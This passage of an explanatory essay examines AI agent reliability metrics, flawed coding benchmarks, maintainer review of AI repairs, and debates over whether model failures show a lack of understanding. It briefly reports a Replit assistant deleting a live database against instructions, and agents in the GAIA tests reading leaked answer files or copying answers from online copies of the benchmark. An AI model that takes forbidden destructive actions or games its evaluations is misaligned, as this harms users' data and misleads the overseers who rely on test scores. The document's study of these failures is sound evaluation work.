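Even a well-calibrated agent may be unable to pick out its own failures. An agent that solves 80% of tasks and claims 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75. Discrimination generally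 improved from a low base on τ-bench but didn't improve noticeably on GAIA.

Safety also improved. The most recent leading models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were minor. Incorrect charges and refunds were still the most common kind. GPT-4o judged the violations from conversation transcripts, so the rates depend on how well that older model reads them. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. In one such incident, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

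### How slow the progress really is

The small rise in overall reliability partly reflects how the team calculated it. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and all 15 agents already scored between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, leaving little room for improvement. Consistency can even fall when an agent gets better. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.

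Some of the rise may also come from higher accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measurements to be independent of accuracy, but their predictability measure, the Brier score, isn't fully independent of it. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always claimed 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it would seem more predictable just by solving more tasks.

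The findings on single dimensions don't depend on these choices about the overall score. Agents vary between runs, some are sensitive to wording, and most are poor at identifying their own failures. The evidence comes from two benchmarks, each with one software setup, so other agents built on the same models could behave differently.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan list reasons their pessimism could be mistaken. Reliability may matter less if accuracy gets high enough, and it may still be improving quickly, even if more slowly than accuracy. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They estimate that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks need an accuracy of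 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a concern. At 99.9%, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day still makes about one mistake a day.

### Errors in the agent tests

The Princeton team had to correct their own measure of consistency. In the first version, they divided an estimate of the variance in a task's results by the largest variance possible at the same success rate, then subtracted the result from 1. But they used the estimate statisticians use to infer the variance of a larger population, which is K/(K − 1) times the variance observed in K runs. With five runs, any task with mixed results scored 1 − 5/4, or −0.25, and the program replaced negative scores with 0. An agent that solved a task in four of five runs therefore got the same consistency score as one that solved it in two.

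Four outside readers noticed the mistake. The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², gives 0.36 for four successes out of five and 0.04 for two out of five. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 in the first version and ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 in the current table. The two versions cover different models, and the team also changed the test software, so the correction may not account for the whole difference.

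Even the corrected score tends to be too high when there are few runs. An agent like B will sometimes succeed five times out of five by luck and get a perfect 1 for that task. On average, five runs would give B a score of about 0.49 instead of its true 0.36. The team says it aims to describe the runs it observed, and the formula is right for that purpose, but readers who want to predict an agent's future behaviour should expect somewhat less consistency than the score indicates.

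The team also found several ways agents could get GAIA's answers. The file with each task's input also contained the correct answer, and the agent had access to the folder that held it. The names of other folders revealed that the task came from GAIA. In many cases, agents went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark and looked up the answer. The team removed the answers and the revealing names and blocked the common sites, but it can't be sure it found every copy online.

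An agent that looks up an answer can get it right every time, so this kind of leak can inflate both accuracy and consistency. Unlike contamination, it can help even a model released before the benchmark existed.

Other faults in the same software made the agents look worse than they were. A missing component caused them to fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, and they had a function for reading files but none for writing them. An earlier study had also found problems in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on this corrected set than on the full set, and predictability was better for almost every agent, because wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they were right.

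### Correct code that fails the tests

OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks it had created in 2024. A model gets a description of a bug and the software's code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

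They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that used another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while the tests also covered two other bugs that the original programmers had fixed at the same time. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

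The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those 82 without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could have caused many of the remaining failures.

Some models had apparently seen benchmark solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model noted in its written reasoning that the setting had probably appeared in a later version of the software. Because the test was faulty, a capable model that had never seen the solution would probably have failed, so passing depended more on memory of contaminated training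 data than on skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken.

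For that audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Some tests were too strict, as in the older benchmark, but others were too lenient and would pass an incomplete repair. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

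The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken and impossible to pass, no model could have scored above about 70%. Models must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks, either because the tests were lenient or because the models guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the solutions.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

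Maintainers, the programmers who run a software project, decide whether to add a proposed change to it. They consider whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions, as well as whether it passes the tests. In METR (2026), four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed repairs by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each repair.

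The maintainers reviewed 265 AI repairs that had passed the automated tests, along with 47 of the original human repairs. The projects had accepted all of these human repairs years before, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline, so a model whose repairs the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores (standard error 2.7). Some rejections were about style, but others were because the repair broke other code or didn't fix the bug. METR found a similar result when it also counted repairs that the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

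These results don't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. METR expects better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed old bugs without their usual automatic checks. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and later models may do better because code quality was the main thing that improved between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

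METR's study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit on faulty tests. The maintainers also reviewed 31 repairs, covering 27 bugs, that had failed the tests, and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid repair. But a benchmark can have many faulty tests and few wrongly rejected repairs, because a repair that fails a test requiring an arbitrary name may be wrong anyway. The maintainers were also strict, as their verdicts on the human repairs show, and 27 bugs from three projects are a small sample. In both studies, passing the tests was not the same as fixing the bug.

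A team choosing a model can learn more by testing it on the team's own work. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an opinion piece by one of its developer advocates, recommends using benchmarks to rule out weak models, then comparing the rest on five to ten everyday tasks and repeating the runs. This is sensible, but a test that small can reveal only large differences. With ten tasks and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error of a single run is about 13 points.

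### Use with and without expert supervision

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. A programmer who reviews an assistant's code can reject the failures, but when an agent issues refunds on its own, nobody can catch a wrong one before it reaches the customer.

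Human involvement helps only if the person can tell good output from bad and give the system the information it needs. A team led from Oxford tested this with medical advice in a randomised trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

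Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The models clearly had the medical knowledge, but the participants had to decide which symptoms to mention and which of the model's suggestions to believe. A written exam leaves out both steps, so the failure lies as much in the exam's construct validity as in the models. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but the trial doesn't show how they would do. Its participants were also acting out situations instead of seeking help for themselves.

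Supervision worked much better in the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026 the port became a documented example of AI agents succeeding at substantial real engineering under human supervision. Porting means rewriting software for a different language or platform while keeping its behaviour the same. This suits an agent that is capable but inconsistent, because the existing program already defines the right behaviour. Supervisors can compare the two versions and have the agents redo whatever doesn't match. Under these conditions, an agent like B, which would solve only a third of its tasks five times in a row, can eventually get nearly all of them right. Silent errors are much harder to catch in data analysis because there is often no finished version to compare with.

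## Whether these failures show a lack of understanding

Researchers who accept that models miscount legs, misapply definitions and take illegal turns in Manhattan still disagree about what these failures mean. The field was split before most of the evidence existed. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% said that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% said it could not. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites the survey as evidence of a stark division, though the question was about what was possible in principle, not what existing models could do.

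People now interpret these failures in four main ways. Some think models match patterns and understand nothing. Others think models are competent, but that problems such as poor perception or an awkward answer format hide it. A third group thinks models really do understand, but to a degree that varies from task to task. A fourth considers the word "understanding" a distraction and cares only about whether a model will succeed on new cases.

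### Matching patterns

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that learning to predict words can teach a model the form of language but not its meaning, because meaning connects words to things outside the text. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", a word that people connect to a sensation but a model can connect only to other words.

This view still has prominent defenders. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Jacob Browning wrote in *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022) that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. In September 2026, the French outlet Alliancy reported that LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). Pieraccini writes in *The AI Illusion* (2026) that some leading supporters of world models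 see language models as a dead end. He shares many of the critics' concerns, but considers language models one of the most remarkable achievements in the history of computing.

LeCun's claim is about human-level intelligence, so it could be true even if models understand many narrower things. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a more general contrast. In their account, human understanding depends on compact mental models of cause and effect, which people can build from little data and use in unfamiliar situations. A language model instead stores an enormous number of correlations, which can produce right answers on a test without any such mental model. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments. When researchers changed the test so that words such as "not" no longer hinted at the answer, its score fell to roughly that of random guessing.

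Mitchell and Krakauer add that models with hundreds of billions of parameters may find correlations that no person would notice, so any test could contain shortcuts that nobody has discovered. That is a good reason to be careful with high scores. But if every success might come from an undiscovered shortcut, no test result could count against the pattern-matching view, and its defenders would have to say what other evidence could.

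The argument that models lack understanding because they learn only from text is also weaker now. Many current models train on pictures as well, which gives their words some connection to things outside language, though they still miscount legs in pictures. Researchers have also found maps inside models trained on taxi routes, which shows that learning to predict a sequence can produce more than surface statistics.

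### Competence hidden by poor performance

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem when studying infants and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows their distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim", so the slip is a failure of performance.

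Babies may drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity. Psychologists therefore tested them with puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests they expected unsupported objects to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract. To get around this, researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

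Firestone recommends the same approach for machines. Some image classifiers confidently labelled meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose a label from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. Other differences remained when the comparison was fair. People find it trivial to judge whether two shapes are the same, but nine image classifiers did hardly better than chance with the same two answers to choose from.

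Those classifiers are old, but *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes similar experiments on recent vision-language models. The models saw two views, from opposite sides, of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes and had to count the cubes of each colour. People got every count right for 93.3% of the objects. The best of the 16 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so for 7.2%.

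The answer format made little difference. Asking twelve open models about one colour at a time raised their accuracy on the colours present only from 32.5% to 33.2%. The three-dimensional view mattered much more. When the researchers laid the same cubes out as flat tiles, the open model Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 52.4%, or to 89.8% if gold and yellow counted as one colour. So the model could count coloured blocks fairly well when it could see each one separately.

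The researchers also trained a probe on the visual information that reaches Qwen's language model, and it recovered all the counts for 65.0% of the objects. Unlike Qwen, the probe had already been trained on this exact task. After Qwen was trained on 800 examples, it got 68.6% right, about the same as the probe. The experiment shows that the visual information was sufficient, but it is weaker evidence that the untrained model could already use it to count and just failed to report the answer.

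What counts as an obstacle also depends on the competence being tested. Someone testing arithmetic can treat the three-dimensional view as an obstacle, but someone testing whether a model can inspect a stack of boxes can't, because inspecting the stack mostly means seeing which boxes are there. Almost any failure could also be blamed on some obstacle after the fact. The explanation becomes testable when its supporters name the obstacle beforehand and show that the failure disappears without it.

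### Understanding that varies from task to task

Another possibility is that models understand some things and not others, or understand the same thing to different degrees. *Agentic Large Language Models* reached roughly this conclusion about GPT-4o's failure to complete a rhyme. The taxi model trained on shortest paths also fits this view, because it represented directions well and most junctions badly.

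Those who hold this view don't have to accept that meaning always requires experience. Mitchell and Krakauer cite researchers who think a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts, and that language models capture much of this. That account fits "Thursday" better than "tickle", because the meaning of "Thursday" consists almost entirely of its relation to the other days of the week, which a model can learn from text.

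Mitchell and Krakauer also suggest that AI may have produced new kinds of understanding, suited to different problems than human understanding is. They mention AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a system could outperform any person at its own task and have no understanding of related ones. This would seem bizarre only to someone who expected it to think like a person.

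"Real but uneven" fits any mixture of successes and failures, so the idea is useful only if it predicts where the gaps will be. Some of the evidence points to a pattern. Models trained on varied data formed much better maps of Manhattan and of Othello boards, and GPT-4 deciphered likely sentences far more often than unlikely ones. One could therefore predict that understanding will be weakest where the training data is narrow or the right answer is unusual. This prediction is worth testing because it could be wrong.

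### Setting the word aside

In the Turing Test, a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Rapaport (2025) observes in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* that people who believe language models have passed the test draw opposite conclusions. Some infer that the models show signs of thinking, while others say that they pass without being intelligent. If both sides agree on how the models behave, it is unclear what they still disagree about.

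One response is to replace the question with something measurable. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework based on questions, answers and explanations, which researchers can adapt to different subjects. The framework is meant to give the debate about machines a firmer basis, not to settle it.

A stricter version drops the word "understanding". A company that wants an agent to issue refunds needs to know how often it will get next month's refunds wrong. Saying that the agent understands refunds helps only if it makes that forecast more accurate. This is sensible for anyone choosing a product, but predicting errors on new cases requires knowing roughly which ones resemble the cases already tested, and behaviour alone may not show that.

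The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), has the best-known argument that behaviour can't settle whether a system is intelligent. He imagines a machine that works as follows:

1. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly.
2. A person types a sentence, and the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it.
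3. The machine picks one of these at random and types its second sentence.
4. The person replies, and the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to anything, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. Similarly, a model that passes a coding test by reciting the original programmer's repair gives little evidence that it can repair code itself.

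Block concludes only that some ways of producing the right behaviour don't count as intelligence. He thinks that Martians who behaved like us would be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from human ones. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

No one could build the machine, because its list of conversations would be too long. If the person could say only 1,000 different things at each turn and took 20 turns, the list would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, about ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Language models are far too small to work this way, so when they respond sensibly to new conversations, they must be doing something more general than looking them up, though they could still be using a large collection of narrow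 rules. Block's argument therefore shows why someone might want to look inside a language model before deciding whether it is intelligent, but it doesn't show that language models lack intelligence.

Someone who cares only about success on new cases can accept all this and still use the machine, since it never gives a bad answer during the hour. But they would still benefit from knowing how it works, because the list covers only one hour. The machine will have no answers in the 61st minute, and no test lasting less than an hour would reveal this.

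### People who can't draw a bicycle

People also have odd gaps in their knowledge. In *The science of cycology*, Lawson (2006) gave people a partial sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. They then had to pick the correct version from four pictures. Many put the chain around both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Others joined the two wheels with a rigid frame, which would make steering impossible.

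| Participants | At least one error in drawing | At least one error in choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 81 non-experts | 44% | 40% |
| 94 non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 60% | 55% |
| 68 cycling experts | 9% | 13% |
| 58 non-experts who could see a real bicycle | 16% | 12% |

The second group's higher error rates seem to come largely from a different mix of participants. Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled, though nearly all of these people had learned how. The study is sometimes oversold, since people who cycled regularly mostly got the bicycle right.

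People also tend not to notice such gaps. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood things such as zips and can openers, then to explain step by step how some of them work. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that people lowered their ratings after trying to explain. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation of how well we understand mechanisms the illusion of explanatory depth. One possible cause, described in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together.

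For both people and models, an absurd mistake about a familiar thing doesn't show a complete lack of understanding, and they can perform competently without knowing how the thing works. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human ability. More than a quarter of the people who answered the car-wash question, for example, chose to walk.

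But the comparison fails in another way. Riding a bicycle doesn't require knowing where the chain goes, so Lawson's participants could do something they couldn't explain. GPT-4o, by contrast, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but then failed to follow it. People sometimes do this too, but the bicycle study doesn't show it.

Looking at the object also helped people much more than it helped models. With a real bicycle in view, non-experts made about as few errors as experts. The models that counted four legs on a five-legged puma had the picture as input, though some may have received it in too little detail, like a person looking at a bicycle from across the street.

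### Mathematics that no one could have memorised

The best evidence that AI capabilities are not an illusion comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is the hardest part. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

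The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, while *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which Epoch AI published in June 2026, has 43. The update corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. These corrections can account for only a small part of the rise, because even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible, a perfect model would have scored 58%, not 5%.

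These problems have known answers, so contamination is conceivable, but it can't explain a correct solution to an open problem, because there is no solution to memorise. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the manuscripts include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a check could contain errors, and mathematicians will need time to judge how new and important the results are.

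If even a modest share of these results are correct, people who say that models only match patterns will have to accept that matching patterns can produce new mathematics. Mitchell and Krakauer anticipated this problem when they asked whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious", or solutions "shortcuts", if these produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

Solving an open problem is a poor test of reliability, however, because it takes only one correct solution, and a program such as Lean can reject any number of failed attempts first. Publishing 722 successes doesn't reveal how many attempts failed. A model could therefore prove new theorems and still make mistakes with customers' refunds.

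### When one failure is repaired

The four views differ most usefully over what should happen after developers fix a particular failure:

| View | Expected effect on related failures |
|---|---|
| Models match patterns | Failures that look like the new training examples disappear, and the rest remain |
| Something hides the competence | Removing the obstacle fixes every task it affected, without training on each one |
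| Understanding is real but uneven | The repair spreads to some related tasks, and spreads further if the training was varied |
| Only success on new cases matters | No prediction, so researchers have to measure how far the repair spreads |

There is little direct evidence so far. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that little was known about how training a model on one visual task affects its other visual abilities.

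Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) ran one of the clearest tests in *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*. They used two small models from the Qwen2-VL family, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, which initially did no better than chance at judging whether a simulated tower of blocks would fall. They trained copies of the models on 10,000 pictures with the right answers, then tested the copies on tasks progressively less like the training.

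The models trained on towers of two to four blocks were right 68% to 83% of the time on new towers of the same heights. They did worse on towers of five to seven blocks, but still better than the untrained models. The improvement didn't carry over robustly to photographs of real towers, even though the question was the same. It also didn't carry over to the closely related question of whether any other blocks in a simulated pyramid would fall if the red one weren't there. Training on the pyramids didn't help with the towers either.

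This is what the pattern-matching view predicts, with some allowance for the taller towers. But the larger models trained on both tasks did well on both and were more robust on the photographs, which fits the idea that varied training generalizes further. All the models were small and are now old. The judgements are also hard, since people averaged only 63% on the towers. The team didn't train people on towers and test them on pyramids, so we don't know how far their improvement would have carried over.

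The experiment with coloured cubes is more puzzling. After training raised Qwen's counting accuracy to 68.6%, the researchers asked it which colours were most common, which can be answered from correct counts. If Qwen had used its counts, it should have been right at least that often, but it was right only 35.0% of the time. Even for objects whose colours it had counted perfectly, it was right only 40.8% of the time.

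When the researchers gave the model its own counts as text, it got 74.2% right overall and 99.4% right where the counts were perfect. So it could count the colours and compare the numbers, but it didn't combine the two steps when it answered from the picture. This doesn't fit well with the idea that training had given the model a general grasp of which colours the object contained. Someone who believes in hidden competence could reply that the model was held back by having to answer without writing the counts down, and the jump in accuracy supports that reply. The result comes from one model and one pair of questions, so it isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

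Fixes to a model's perception seem to carry over to more cases. The finer view let Qwen3.8-27B count both the wolf's five legs and the bird's three, as one would expect if the same obstacle had caused both errors. It didn't help with the five-ringed car logo.

Ordinary progress between generations of models is harder to interpret. In Golsefid's tests, newer models were rarely distracted by irrelevant sentences but still overlooked impossible premises. Scores on very different benchmarks tend to rise together, but perhaps only because developers train for all of them. The companies whose models now draw clocks correctly can more easily find out how far an improvement spreads, since they know whether they trained on clock faces.
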